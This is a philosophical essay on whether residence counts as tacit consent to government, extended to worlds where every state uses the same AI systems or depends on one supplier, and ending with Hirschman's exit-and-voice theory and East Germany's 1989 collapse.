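Harry Beran, a modern defender of consent theory, argued that consent can bind people even when the choice is hard, and that a state could fairly require people to consent or leave. Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, restates two of his examples. Green will die unless he enters a hospital, and the hospital admits only patients who promise to follow its rules. Brown is innocent of murder, but a court will convict her unless she hires an expensive lawyer. In Beran's view, both must keep their promises, and being able to make them even increases their freedom, because it gives them an option they would otherwise lack.

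Klosko agrees that Green and Brown are bound but replies that a gunman's victim gains an option too. If a gunman will spare Blake in return for a promise of $10,000 tomorrow, she is better off promising than being shot, but she owes him nothing. The difference is that the gunman created the danger in order to get the promise, whereas the hospital did not make Green ill. If an agent of the hospital had infected Green with a deadly virus that only that hospital could cure, and the hospital had then made him sign over half his income for life, he would not be bound. Klosko's requirement of "independence" is that whoever receives a promise must not have created the predicament in order to obtain it.

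A state that tells an eighteen-year-old to consent or leave fails this test. He was already living at home, so his promise only protects him from the state's own threat to remove him. Klosko grants that the case is less simple than a robbery, because the state has probably been providing the eighteen-year-old with benefits for years. He thinks the state could withdraw some of those benefits from people who refuse to consent, which would return them to the position they were in before it helped them. But a state can't easily withhold its main benefits, such as defence, from individuals.

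Independence is harder to apply when a state makes no demand and merely treats staying as consent. Hume's prince did not cause the peasant to know only one language, and nobody may have intended the peasant to be poor. If only the costs that a ruler imposes could defeat consent, the peasant would have consented by staying and the Muscovite would not, though neither could leave. That is hard to believe. Who created a predicament matters a great deal to whether a promise made in it binds, but the peasant has made no promise. He has only stayed, and his poverty explains that as fully as a guarded border would.

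In later work that Puryear quotes, Simmons takes a position that applies to both men. He says that when people consent only because they have no other options, their consent typically does not bind them, especially if somebody removed the options to compel it. He adds that a state exploits people's vulnerability when it makes them choose between consenting and emigrating, even if it does not exactly coerce them. Exploitation can matter in Beran's hospital too. Suppose the only hospital for miles had nothing to do with Green's illness but demanded half his income for life. The demand would pass Klosko's test, but most people would think that Green could dispute the bill.

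Whether a ruler is unjust is a separate question from how hard he is to refuse. John Rawls held that consent to clearly unjust institutions does not bind, because such institutions are themselves a kind of extortion. Simmons disagrees. A promise to a scoundrel can bind if the scoundrel did not extort it, and a person whom an unjust institution isn't threatening can likewise freely consent to its authority, though she may also have a duty to fight it. Nor does silence count as consent to a just ruler if nobody can refuse him.

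### What the defenders can save

Puryear thinks the debate about exits matters less than it seems. He borrows an example from Locke's *Essay*, in which a man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. The man stays willingly, although he could not have left. Puryear thinks most people in liberal democracies are like him. They want to live where they do and would stay even if leaving were easy, unlike someone who climbs a tree to escape a flood and is there only because the alternative is worse. He grants that people who want to leave and can't have not consented by residing, and guesses that they are probably fewer than one in ten people in the United States.

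He offers no survey for that guess, but it may be right. Even so, willing residence does not show consent when residents have no way to refuse. In another of Puryear's examples, a host announces at a party that anyone who stays past ten o'clock agrees to let him charge their credit card towards the cleaning. A guest who hears this and then loses track of time has to pay. But suppose the host had locked the doors at half past nine. A guest who was enjoying herself and never tried the handle would have stayed willingly, but she could still refuse to pay. Her staying would not count as consent, because she had no way to turn down the charge.

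The host can also set terms only because it is his house. If a neighbour announced that anyone still in the street at ten owed him money, nobody would owe him anything. A state that treats staying in its territory as consent must already have some right to set terms there, and this right is part of what the residents' consent was supposed to give it.

Dietrich defends Locke by giving up the claim that most people have consented. In his view, Hume's arguments show at most that hardly any state meets Locke's standard, and the standard may still be correct. A state could meet it by telling residents what staying means and giving them the widest possible rights of exit, including secession and an area for people who want no government. Anyone who then stayed would have consented, even if he could not have what he most wanted. Dietrich imagines a socialist who finds nobody to share his ideal and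 would rather stay in the existing state than emigrate, live in anarchy or join his neighbours' new vegan republic. The socialist has still consented, because he had no right to make other people take part in his project.

Dietrich is right that a test can be correct even if nearly everyone fails it. He also accepts the consequence, which Locke would not have liked, that most citizens today have no political obligation, though they still have ordinary moral duties not to kill or steal. Hume would count that consequence as a refutation of the test, because he thinks general opinion is the only standard for settling moral questions, and nearly everyone believes that people owe allegiance to their governments. Both agree that few people have consented, but Hume rejects the claim that only a person's own consent can oblige them to obey, whereas Dietrich keeps it and concludes that most people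 have no such obligation.

### How free people are to leave

Borders have changed since Hume wrote about his peasant. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs' *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025) puts the number of international migrants at 304 million in 2024, or 3.7 per cent of the world's population, up from about 154 million in 1990. Global Issues' *Migrant deaths climb sharply in 2026, new UN data shows* (2026) reports that the UN's migration agency was still using this figure in August 2026 and that nearly half of these migrants live within their own region. The count covers people living outside their country of birth or, where birth data are missing, outside their country of citizenship (Destatis, *304 million migrants worldwide*).

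Far fewer people migrate in any one year, though the number has grown quickly. News.at's *Jährliche weltweite Migration hat sich seit 2000 fast verdreifacht* (2026) reports a study in *Nature* estimating that 13 million people migrated in 2000 and about 35 million in 2023. Population growth does not account for the rise. Even so, fewer than one person in two hundred migrated in 2023.

These numbers don't show how many of the other 96 per cent are content to stay and how many want to leave but can't. They also don't show how many migrants were refusing a government's authority, since people move for work, family and education too.

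The chance to leave is also unequal. *UN migration agency report warns restrictive migration policies push migrants onto deadlier routes* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) says the agency's World Migration Report 2026 found legal routes opening up for people from wealthier countries while people from poorer ones face increasing restrictions. So staying is still weakest as evidence of consent for poorer people, as it was in 1748. *Migration gains are at risk* (IT-Online, 2026), an account of the same report, adds that conflict and other pressures had displaced more than 120 million people by the end of 2024, and that most displacement happens within countries. Many of these people have lost their homes but remain in the same country, and it would be absurd to treat their staying as acceptance of its government.

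Some modern governments have also restricted exit, as the Muscovites did. East Germany kept most of its citizens from leaving for the West until 1989, and North Korea still forbids its people to leave without permission. Many other countries let courts or officials stop particular people from going abroad, such as defendants awaiting trial. Governments can also control exit less visibly, through passports. A traveller normally needs one from her own state, so if she wants to refuse her government's authority by leaving, she must first get a document from that government.

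Klosko notes that a person with permission to leave and the money to do so still needs another country to accept him. Human rights law recognises a right to leave any country but no general right to enter a foreign one. IT-Online quotes Amy Pope, who heads the UN's migration agency, as saying of the 2026 report that "every country has the right to shape its own migration policies".

Every state could therefore respect a woman's right to leave her country while all the other states refused her a visa. She would be as unable to go as if her own government had stopped her. This differs from the freedom to marry, because a man can remain single if everyone he asks turns him down, but a woman who leaves one country has to go somewhere else, and nearly all habitable land now belongs to some state.

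If other countries have closed their borders to a resident, her own government may have done her no wrong, but it still cannot cite her staying as agreement. Hume's best example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country, and he could consent only because the country he chose had let him in.

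## When there is no other country to go to

Even if another country admits an emigrant, she may not escape what she wanted to leave. If she objects to high taxes or a war, she can look for a country with lower taxes or no war. But if she objects to AI systems deciding people's cases, and every country uses the same systems, she cannot refuse them by moving.

Destinations can therefore disappear gradually. States might all use much the same AI systems, and later all depend on one supplier or one foreign power. In the extreme case, a single regime would govern everywhere, as in setting C.

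### The same systems in every country

Suppose Marta's country uses an AI system to score applications for housing, disability benefits and parole. She thinks a person should decide such cases. Other countries would admit her, and she could afford to go. They have different taxes and schools, but they all use much the same scoring system, so she stays.

The argument from residence is as strong as it ever was for most of what Marta's government does, because she could have refused by leaving, and leaving would not have ruined her. It fails for the scoring system, because any consent she may have given does not cover it. Choosing one option over others shows how a person ranks their differences, but not whether she accepts the features they share. A motorist who drives past one petrol station to fill up at a cheaper one has not accepted the fuel duty that both charge.

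People sometimes agree to terms that every seller imposes. A man who hires a car accepts a liability clause that any other hire firm would also require, but he signs the agreement, and he could have taken the train. Marta has signed nothing, so her choice of country is the only possible evidence of her consent, and every country she could have chosen has the system.

In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit makes a similar demand of any theory that treats staying as consent. Citizens must be free to leave an objectionable state for one that is not similarly objectionable. He argues that open borders everywhere would not be enough, because every state might still dominate its members, by which he means have the power to interfere in their lives at will. People could then choose only which state dominated them, just as workers who can change jobs freely may find that every firm dominates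 its staff.

Whether moving to a similar country counts as refusal depends on what the person objects to. Two countries' ministries may license the same model, while only one lets rejected applicants insist on a human decision. If Marta objects to scores that nobody reviews, she can refuse them by moving to the country with human review. A neighbour who objects to any machine reading his medical file cannot refuse that by moving anywhere. A country with one distinctive safeguard therefore gives people who care about it a real choice, even if it uses the same software as every other country.

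Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, expects AI to make such choices rarer. He argues that people could leave a service on the early internet because its protocols were open, whereas AI deepens dependency and is becoming so embedded in everyday systems that disengaging from it is impractical. He excepts open-source models and tools that people can run and modify themselves. His essay is an opinion piece with no measurements. If he is right, an emigrant might leave one ministry's AI behind but still have to deal with the same few companies' models at banks and clinics in the next country.

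### Changing one sovereign for another

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised two objections to tacit consent in *Law's Empire* (1986). The first, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 9 Dworkin, selection from Law's Empire*, is that binding consent requires a freer choice than "declining to build a life from nothing under a foreign flag". The second is that an emigrant only exchanges one sovereign for another, so she never gets the chance to live without one. This second objection applies even to people who, unlike Hume's peasant, have the money, languages and visas to leave easily.

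Whether the point about destinations succeeds depends on what a consent theorist is trying to show. Most people without property have to rent from some landlord, but a tenant who compared three flats and took one has still agreed to pay that landlord. She never agreed to a world in which people like her must pay rent, but her landlord's claim to the rent doesn't depend on that. Likewise, a woman who moves from France to Portugal after comparing their laws may have accepted Portugal's authority, even though she had to live under some state.

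Locke cannot use this reply, because his theory requires her to have agreed to live under a government at all, which is why he needed empty places. A more modest consent theorist could start, as Pettit does, by taking the existence of states as given, though Pettit himself rejects consent theory. History has left us with states, he says, and none dares give up its power because others might take over its people and territory. The theorist could then claim only that residents choose their state from among those that exist.

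The modest claim holds only if the states differ. If the three landlords have agreed to charge the same rent, the tenant's choice of flat does not show that she finds the rent acceptable. Dworkin's objection therefore gets stronger as sovereigns become more alike. It is decisive when a single sovereign governs everywhere, because emigrating would not even change which sovereign a person lives under.

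### Many governments, one supplier

Suppose next that states keep their own parliaments, courts and borders, but all get their AI systems from one company, or from companies under one foreign government. The supplier can change how every ministry's system interprets a claim, or switch the systems off, so residents have less choice between states than the differences in their laws suggest.

Marta's staying might show that she accepts her own government, but it would not show that she accepts the supplier's power. A patient who lets her doctor read her records has not agreed to let the maker of the clinic's software rewrite them. Marta may also not know that the supplier has this power. A public notice would inform her, but she would still have no country to move to where the supplier had no influence.

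A defender could answer that Marta's government agreed on her behalf. This is reasonable if the government could have refused. When a parliament picks one of five suppliers after a public debate, citizens who accept the parliament have some reason to accept its choice. But a government that cannot run its hospitals or tax office without the supplier is in much the same position as Hume's peasant. It keeps the contract because it has no way to end it, and it cannot consent for its citizens to something it was never free to refuse.

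A foreign government can cut off access to AI quickly, as happened in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries got no notice, and their contracts gave them no remedy. According to *Why governance and visibility are the real defense against AI sovereignty risks*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the head of a security company, access returned two and a half weeks later, but one model remained restricted to a few approved organisations in the United States.

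Here the United States withdrew a tool but did not tell any foreign ministry how to decide a claim, so the episode is evidence of dependence rather than foreign rule. It would have been closer to rule if ministries had already handed their decisions over to these models, because an order from Washington would then have halted decisions about people who neither lived nor voted in the United States.

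### One regime everywhere

In setting C, the third link in the argument fails because nothing a person could do would count as refusing. The fourth link, about what she would lose by refusing, then has nothing to apply to. The first link also fails, because staying can be a sign of agreement only if she could have done something else, and here she would stay whether or not she agreed.

The regime might treat some other inaction as agreement. In *Constitutional Legitimacy*, Barnett (2003) considers the suggestion that people consent to a government by not overthrowing it. He replies that passivity does not show consent when resistance requires a large enough sacrifice, and that when too few people band together to resist, this does not show whether any one of them agreed. Both replies would be stronger against a world regime, because rebels could not retreat across a border or get help from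 a foreign power.

A woman living under the regime could still refuse consent by announcing in the main square that she does not accept its authority. Nobody could then say that she had tacitly consented, but the regime would go on governing her exactly as before. Her neighbours, seeing this, might keep quiet only because they saw no point in speaking, so their silence would be poor evidence of agreement.

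### What an observer can learn from staying

Barnett calls remaining in a country "highly ambiguous" even when people can leave, since they may stay for a job or family rather than out of agreement. Many Jews stayed in Germany before the Holocaust when they had a chance to escape, and Barnett points out that this does not show they assented to the Nuremberg laws.

Ambiguous evidence can still be worth something. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much. Suppose that 40 per cent of a country's people endorse its regime and that the borders are open. Of those who endorse the regime, 95 per cent stay, and of everyone else, 30 per cent stay. The probability that a person who stays endorses the regime is then

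(0.95 × 0.40) ÷ (0.95 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.60) = 0.38 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 0.68.

An observer who knows only that a resident stayed should raise the estimated probability that she endorses the regime from 40 to 68 per cent. In a second case, leaving becomes almost impossible, and 99 per cent of endorsers and 98 per cent of the others stay. The two cases compare as follows for a country that began with 1,000 people.

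| | Open borders | Almost no way out |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsers who stay | 380 of 400 | 396 of 400 |
| Others who stay | 180 of 600 | 588 of 600 |
| Everyone who stays | 560 | 984 |
| Share of stayers who endorse the regime | 68% | 40% |

How much an observer learns from a person's staying depends on the ratio between the rates at which endorsers and other people stay. With open borders, endorsers are about three times as likely to stay. When there is almost no way out, the two rates are nearly equal, so staying hardly changes the observer's estimate. If nobody can leave, both rates are 100 per cent and the estimate stays at exactly 40 per cent.

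The share of people who stay is the wrong measure of support for a ruler. In the example, there is much less evidence of support for the regime that keeps 98 per cent of its population than for the one that loses nearly half.

People who dislike a system and people who approve of it can also stay at the same rate when the borders are open. If every country uses the scoring system that Marta dislikes, people who dislike it have no more reason to leave than people who approve of it. Perhaps 90 per cent of both groups stay and the rest move for work. Staying would then be no evidence of what people think of the system, even though anyone could have left.

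Davis's view that tacit consent is a rebuttable presumption is also weaker here. Presuming something about people who behave in a certain way is sensible when it is usually true of them. When everyone stays, presuming that a resident agrees is no better founded than guessing about someone picked at random from the whole population.

Better evidence that residents endorse a regime would still not show that they consent to it. A surgeon should not operate just because there is a 68 per cent chance that the patient would welcome the operation. Even certainty would not be enough if she was awake and nobody had asked her. Barnett describes consent as a message one person communicates to others. Staying under a regime that nobody can leave doesn't communicate anything, even when the resident is perfectly happy.

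### Whether it matters who closed the exits

A single regime could arise by conquest, begin as a federation that countries joined by referendum, or be the only government left after a catastrophe. The calculation gives the same result in each case, because it depends on how many people of each kind stay, not on what stops them from leaving.

The history matters more to what the regime owes people. A conqueror who destroyed every alternative has wronged those who would have used one. By Klosko's test, even an express oath to him would not bind if he had closed the exits to extract it, though an oath to a government that merely survived the catastrophe might. Closing a border can also be evidence of what people think of their government, since a government that builds a wall presumably expects them to leave. The Berlin Wall was evidence of this kind, although East Germans' staying behind it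 was not.

The federation has the best claim to consent, but only from some people and only for a while. Adults who voted to join may have expressly agreed, but those who voted against did not. Locke argued that a father cannot bind his son, and by the same reasoning no parent's vote binds their children. After about eighty years, hardly anyone alive would have voted in the referendum.

Even if the regime began innocently, that would excuse it less as time went on. Pettit thinks people cannot reasonably complain about having to live under some state, because nobody now imposes the system of states and no state can safely abandon it. He mentions a world state only as an unlikely limit, and says that states that merged into one would still preserve the system. But he excuses existing states because they keep their power for fear of other states, and a world state would have no others to fear.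 It could divide itself in two or give up some territory. If it did neither, people would have someone to complain to, because their lack of an exit would be one government's decision.

### The older debate about world government

Philosophers argued about world government long before AI. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred separate states, despite the risk of war, to a universal monarchy formed by one power absorbing the others. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so such a monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy.

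Kant was not worried about consent, and he did not think that subjects' duty to obey depended on having somewhere else to go. As Pettit notes, he held that the subjects of even a tyrannical government may use "the freedom of the pen" to persuade their ruler but must not call for a new regime. His objection to universal monarchy is partly a prediction that laws weaken with distance and that so large a government will collapse. AI might make that prediction less reliable. One reason laws weaken with distance is that rulers depend on faraway officials to apply them, whereas software can apply a rule the same way in every province. A universal monarchy that ruled through AI might be as soulless as Kant feared and still not collapse.

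In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan worries that a bad world government might last. The totalitarian states of the twentieth century had freer and richer neighbours, whose example weakened people's faith in the system at home. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours. This affects approval as well as exit, because people judge a government partly by comparison, and more of them may endorse the only one they have ever seen. The 40 per cent in the Bayesian example might rise to 60 without any improvement in the regime.

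Defenders of a democratic world state, such as the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö in *Global Democracy* (2008), want everyone to elect a common parliament. On this view, a government can be legitimate because the people under it have an equal say, whether or not they have anywhere else to go. Suppose some islanders govern themselves by vote and have never met anyone else. If a ship arrived and offered passage to anyone who wanted to leave, it would be odd to say that the island's laws only then became legitimate.

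The islanders show that legitimacy may not require somewhere else to go, but they don't show that anyone consents by staying on the island. Voting doesn't clearly show consent either. Barnett points out that some people vote in self-defence, to make a bad result a little less likely. He also objects that if people count as consenting whether they vote for the winner, vote for the loser or don't vote at all, nobody has a way to refuse. He concludes that a constitution without unanimous consent can be legitimate only if its procedures give adequate assurance that the laws are just. A world state could in principle meet that standard.

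Pettit argues instead that citizens must share equally in controlling the state. In his example, you ask a friend to keep your passport and return it only at a week's notice. If you then want to fly off for the weekend and the friend refuses to hand it over, he interferes with you but does not dominate you, because he is following your terms. No citizen can set the state's terms alone. But Pettit thinks that if all have equal influence over the state, on terms that all can accept, someone who loses a decision can regard it as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile will.

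A world state might have trouble passing this test. People in a region that lost every important vote for fifty years would reasonably doubt that bad luck played much of a part. They could not emigrate to a country where more people shared their views, as they might hope to in a world of many states, so they would have only the constitution to protect them.

### If the ruler is an algorithm

Setting C might have no human ruler. Philosophers call rule by algorithms "algocracy". Danaher (2016), in *The threat of algocracy*, warned that we may be creating decision-making processes that limit opportunities for human participation. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, treats Danaher's as the leading argument that algocracy is illegitimate because people cannot see how it reaches its decisions. Volkov replies that this opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to breaches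 of rulers' obligations and the public's rights, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense. He concludes that standards of legitimacy made for human rulers apply less strongly to algorithms, and that critics of algocracy need new arguments.

This has some merit. A magistrate who hides her reasons wrongs the defendant because she owes him an explanation, but a scoring program that cannot explain its scores may be like a thermostat, which doesn't owe anybody anything.

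But the argument from staying fails in setting C because the residents cannot leave, whatever kind of thing rules them. If a valley were the only habitable place on earth, people would not consent to its floods by living there, even though a river has no duties. Volkov's point may also weaken the algorithm's claim to authority. If a program cannot have duties, it is doubtful that it can have a right to people's obedience. People might have good reason to do as it says, as they have reason to heed a flood warning, but this would not be a political obligation.

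Human beings also decide whether to install such a program and whether to keep it. Pettit considers a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens would wish. He doubts that any robot could keep the law up to date as technology and people's interests change, though more capable AI may weaken that doubt. He also objects that, however capable the robot is, later generations will be subject to the will of those who introduced it unless people can question the arrangement and decide whether to keep it. *Beyond transparency* similarly argues that explanations of government algorithms should help the public to scrutinise these systems' power and assign responsibility. As long as some people are responsible, the ordinary standards apply to them. Volkov's claim matters most once nobody can change the system, and it would be strange if people lost their grounds for complaint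 at that point.

### How far away setting C is

No regime governs everywhere today, and the two states that lead in AI are rivals. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. American developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also compete with one another. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy.

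Dependence on a foreign supplier is much closer to present conditions. Woodward and Rogoyski describe every state except the United States and China as dependent to some degree. The cost of building the most advanced models multiplies by two to three and a half each year, and they think only a handful of states could hope to keep up.

Open-weight models offer these states a partial way out, because a supplier cannot easily withdraw a model that a government already runs on its own machines. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that such models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap can be wide on particular tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a British and American government assessment, published in July 2026, of the hacking ability of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3. On a simulated corporate network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared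 with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the exercise in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not get the same performance from them.

A benefits office doesn't need a model that can break into corporate networks, and could probably manage with one some months out of date. It matters more whether the state can run and adapt the model itself, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI sell products to governments seeking independence, but a Stanford report described in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) found that these often keep countries dependent on American technology. Countries get more control over where their systems are and which law applies to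 them, but not over the underlying technology. *Sovereign AI* (2025) also describes large American companies as dominating AI infrastructure and foundation models, though it notes attempts to build alternatives. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN, for example, is developing Arabic language models.

Woodward and Rogoyski think that smaller states can realistically control how they run, deploy and govern models, even if they cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. That control matters for consent. A country that decides which law applies to an imported system can still require a human to review the system's decisions, or forbid it to score parole applications. Marta could then choose between countries with different rules about AI, if one of them would admit her. But moving from one dependent country to another would not free her from the effects of decisions made in Washington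 or Beijing.

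## How exit and voice restrain rulers, and what AI changes

When people are free to leave a country, their staying can be evidence of what they think of it. The freedom to leave also gives a ruler who needs taxpayers and soldiers a reason to treat people well, because they might otherwise go. This protects people whether or not they have ever consented.

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the best-known account of this pressure in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He wanted to explain how firms, organisations and states recover from decline, not to offer a theory of consent. He argued that members can respond to decline with exit, which means leaving, or with voice, which means trying to change a country, organisation or service from within by complaint, protest or vote.

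### How organisations learn that they are failing

Suppose a state school gets worse. Some parents move their children to a private school, and the head sees enrolment fall without learning why. Other parents come to a meeting and tell her that the maths lessons have been hopeless since two teachers left. She learns more from voice than from exit, but voice takes time and usually needs other people's help, whereas a family can leave on its own.

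The parents who care most about teaching are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained most effectively. Easy exit can therefore weaken voice within an organisation. Hirschman had been struck by Nigeria's state railway, which kept losing freight to lorries without improving. Its most demanding customers had left, but this did not hurt it much because the treasury covered its losses. Hirschman concluded that a monopoly is sometimes better for quality than weak competition, since demanding customers who cannot leave keep complaining.

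Hirschman saw loyalty as an attachment that makes members stay longer than they otherwise would. This gives the organisation time to recover, and loyalty also encourages members to try voice in the meantime. He thought loyal members' complaints carry more weight if those members might still leave.

Hirschman also thought that people with nowhere else to go may speak up more. His example was the Republican Party in 1964, when conservatives who would never have joined the Democrats worked so hard inside their own party that it nominated Barry Goldwater. This ran against models of two-party elections, which suggested that a party could ignore its most committed supporters because they would never vote for the other side.

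In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman treated voice as burdensome and exit as generally easy, unless loyalty made it painful. He later wrote that the wave of protest after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings, both in 1970, had reminded him that this reasoning applied only in normal times. Someone angry enough may want to march for its own sake, as well as for the chance of changing policy.

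### A game between a citizen and a government

Hirschman never said exactly when a ruler will give way. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned his ideas into a game between a government and one citizen or group of citizens. In the game, the government has deliberately taken something from the citizen, perhaps by raising her taxes, and would like to keep it. Hirschman had instead imagined organisations that decline by accident and would correct the decline if they knew about it.

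Two of his words also have different meanings in the game. "Loyalty" means that the citizen accepts the loss and carries on as before, whatever she feels about it. "Exit" means withdrawing support in any way, including working less, moving savings or voting against the government, as well as emigrating.

The disputed benefit is worth 1. Exit is worth E to the citizen, complaining lowers her payoff by c, and her loyalty is worth L to the government.

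1. The citizen leaves, stays silent or complains. If she leaves, she gets E and the government keeps the benefit, worth 1. If she stays silent, she gets 0 and the government has both the benefit and a loyal citizen, worth 1 + L.
2. If she complains, the government either gives the benefit back or ignores her. If it gives the benefit back, she ends up with 1 − c and the government with L.
3. If the government ignores her, she leaves or stays. Leaving gives her E − c and the government 1. Staying gives her −c and the government 1 + L.

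Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do next, so solving the game means starting at the end. A citizen whom the government has ignored cannot recover what she lost by complaining, whether she leaves or stays. She will therefore leave only if E is greater than 0, in which case Clark, Golder and Golder say she has a credible exit threat.

The government can predict whether she would stay or leave if ignored. If she would stay, ignoring her gives it 1 + L and conceding gives it only L, so it ignores her. If she would leave, ignoring her gives it 1 and conceding gives it L, so it concedes only when L is greater than 1. A government for which L is greater than 1 is "dependent" on her, and any other is "autonomous".

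So the citizen complains at the start of the game only if she expects the government to concede and values winning (1 − c) at least as much as leaving. The table shows four cases in which complaining lowers her payoff by c = 0.2.

| Her exit (E) | Her loyalty to the government (L) | What happens | She gets | The government gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | She complains and the government concedes | 0.8 | 2 |
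| 0.3 | 0.5 | She leaves at once | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2 | She leaves at once | 0.9 | 1 |
| −0.5 | Any value | She stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |

In the second case the government would ignore her, so complaining first would leave her with 0.1 instead of 0.3. In the third the government would give way, but leaving is so attractive that she leaves without asking. Clark, Golder and Golder compare her to wealthy parents who could force a state school to improve but send their children to a private one.

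The last case matters most for people who cannot escape their ruler. The citizen stays silent whatever the value of L. Even if her loyalty were worth 100 to the government, it would get 101 by ignoring her and 100 by conceding. A ruler may need its subjects badly and still take what it likes from them, as long as withdrawing their support would leave them worse off.

### Why people are silent

A person may be silent because she is content, or because she has lost a great deal and sees no point in complaining. The Bayesian example showed that staying is hardly evidence of support when almost nobody can leave, and the game gives a reason to be equally careful about silence. Clark, Golder and Golder warn against concluding from the quiet in China or North Korea that those governments could do without their people's support. Observers made a similar mistake about East Germany, which looked stable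 until its people got a way out.

A citizen may also stay silent because her ability to leave has deterred the government from giving her anything to complain about. In an extended version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the benefit, and a complaint lowers the government's payoff as well as the citizen's. Suppose again that E is 0.3 and L is 2. If the government takes nothing, it has a loyal citizen, worth 2. If it takes the benefit, she complains, and it ends up giving the benefit back and losing something from the complaint as well. It therefore does better to take nothing.

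Counting protests is a poor way to measure people's power, because the strongest citizens don't need to protest and the weakest don't dare to or don't see the use. A government that cites its subjects' silence as consent has the same problem, since the silent subjects may be strong or weak.

The threat of exit can restrain how heavily a government taxes. Suppose a factory owner earns 100 a year, and the state can tax her at 20 or 40 per cent. At the higher rate she will move the factory abroad, which takes a year, so the state can collect 20 every year or 40 once. By the formula that Clark, Golder and Golder derive, the state will keep the tax low if it values next year's revenue at no less than 1 − 20/40, or half, of this year's. If she owned a mine instead, she could not move it, and the state could tax her at 40 per cent every year.

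They use this reasoning to explain why representative government grew in seventeenth-century England. Wealth was shifting from land, which the crown could easily count and tax, to wool, trade and finance, whose owners could hide or move it. Monarchs who needed money for wars had to start listening to these people.

A government's dependence on some of its subjects protects those subjects, but it protects others only if they happen to want the same things. Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929 responded to the industries that used advanced technology, whose skilled people could go elsewhere, and preyed on the rest of the population.

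People who cannot leave can sometimes bluff. Suppose the government values each person's loyalty at 2 but cannot tell which complainers would leave if ignored. If it concedes to all of them, it gets 2 from each. If it ignores them all, it gets 1 from each who leaves and 3 from each who stays. Conceding is better for the government when more than half would leave. Those who could never have left then get their benefits back too. Clark, Golder and Golder therefore think that people without a credible exit threat should avoid revealing that they lack one.

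The only earlier formal model they know of, Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, also ties voice to exit. It treats voice as members' capacity to help set policy. Building that capacity takes resources, but it gives members a share of what everyone gains when nobody leaves, and there is no such gain where nobody could leave anyway.

### Protest by people who cannot leave

Both models seem to contradict Hirschman's claim about people with nowhere else to go. Critics reply that the models leave out the hardest part of politics, which is getting many people to act together. Clark, Golder and Golder allow their "citizen" to be a group, but they assume the group can already act as one.

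Being unable to leave may help people form a group. If a dictator multiplies the price of water by five, each household knows that its neighbours are in the same trouble, because nobody can do without water. Someone who sees a few people protesting then has good reason to expect others to join. If richer households could buy from a private supplier, they would probably stay at home, and the protest would lose people with money and connections. People who rarely move also tend to know one another, which makes organising easier.

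If this is right, a little freedom to leave could be worse for people than either a lot or none, because the departures might weaken protest without doing the ruler much harm.

Protest can also work by informing a ruler. A dictator who does not know how high he can push the price may raise it in stages and stop when crowds begin to gather. Even a greedy king who wants to tax next year's harvest does not want the peasants so poor that they eat their seed corn, so he gains by listening to them, whether or not they can leave. In the game, by contrast, everyone knows everything and whatever one side gets the other loses, so the government never learns anything useful from a complaint.

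The game's result also depends on when protest harms the government. In the game, protest does all its harm before the government chooses how to respond, so conceding can't reduce that harm. Suppose instead that a strike goes on until the government concedes, and that sitting it out would lower the government's payoff by 1.5. If the strikers have no exit, ignoring them is now worth 1 + L − 1.5, which is 0.5 less than conceding, so the government concedes even though the strikers can't leave.

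This is partly a dispute about words. Clark, Golder and Golder count working less as exit, so they might say that strikers do have an exit. Being able to withhold something a ruler needs is what matters for his subjects, whether they do it by leaving the country or by striking. A single world government would remove only the first option.

### Emigration and protest in East Germany

East Germany was a dramatic test of Hirschman's ideas. For most of its history, exit seemed to work against voice, because people who might have led an opposition were living abroad. Even after it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, the government got rid of some critics by letting them go or pushing them out. In 1976 it stripped the singer Wolf Biermann of his citizenship while he was on tour in West Germany, and over the years it released thousands of political prisoners to the West for money.

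In 1989 East Germans used both exit and voice. Hungary began to open its border with Austria in May, and large numbers of East Germans left for the West by that route. In Leipzig, crowds demonstrated on thirteen Mondays in a row from 25 September, peaking at more than 300,000 people on 6 November. The Berlin Wall opened three days later, and within a year East Germany had ceased to exist.

In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) accepted that events in East Germany followed a more complex pattern than he had described in 1970. People had usually treated leaving and protesting as alternatives, but in East Germany flight and demonstrations together brought down the regime. His essay is a historical case study based on documents, published accounts and his own conversations in Leipzig, Dresden and Berlin.

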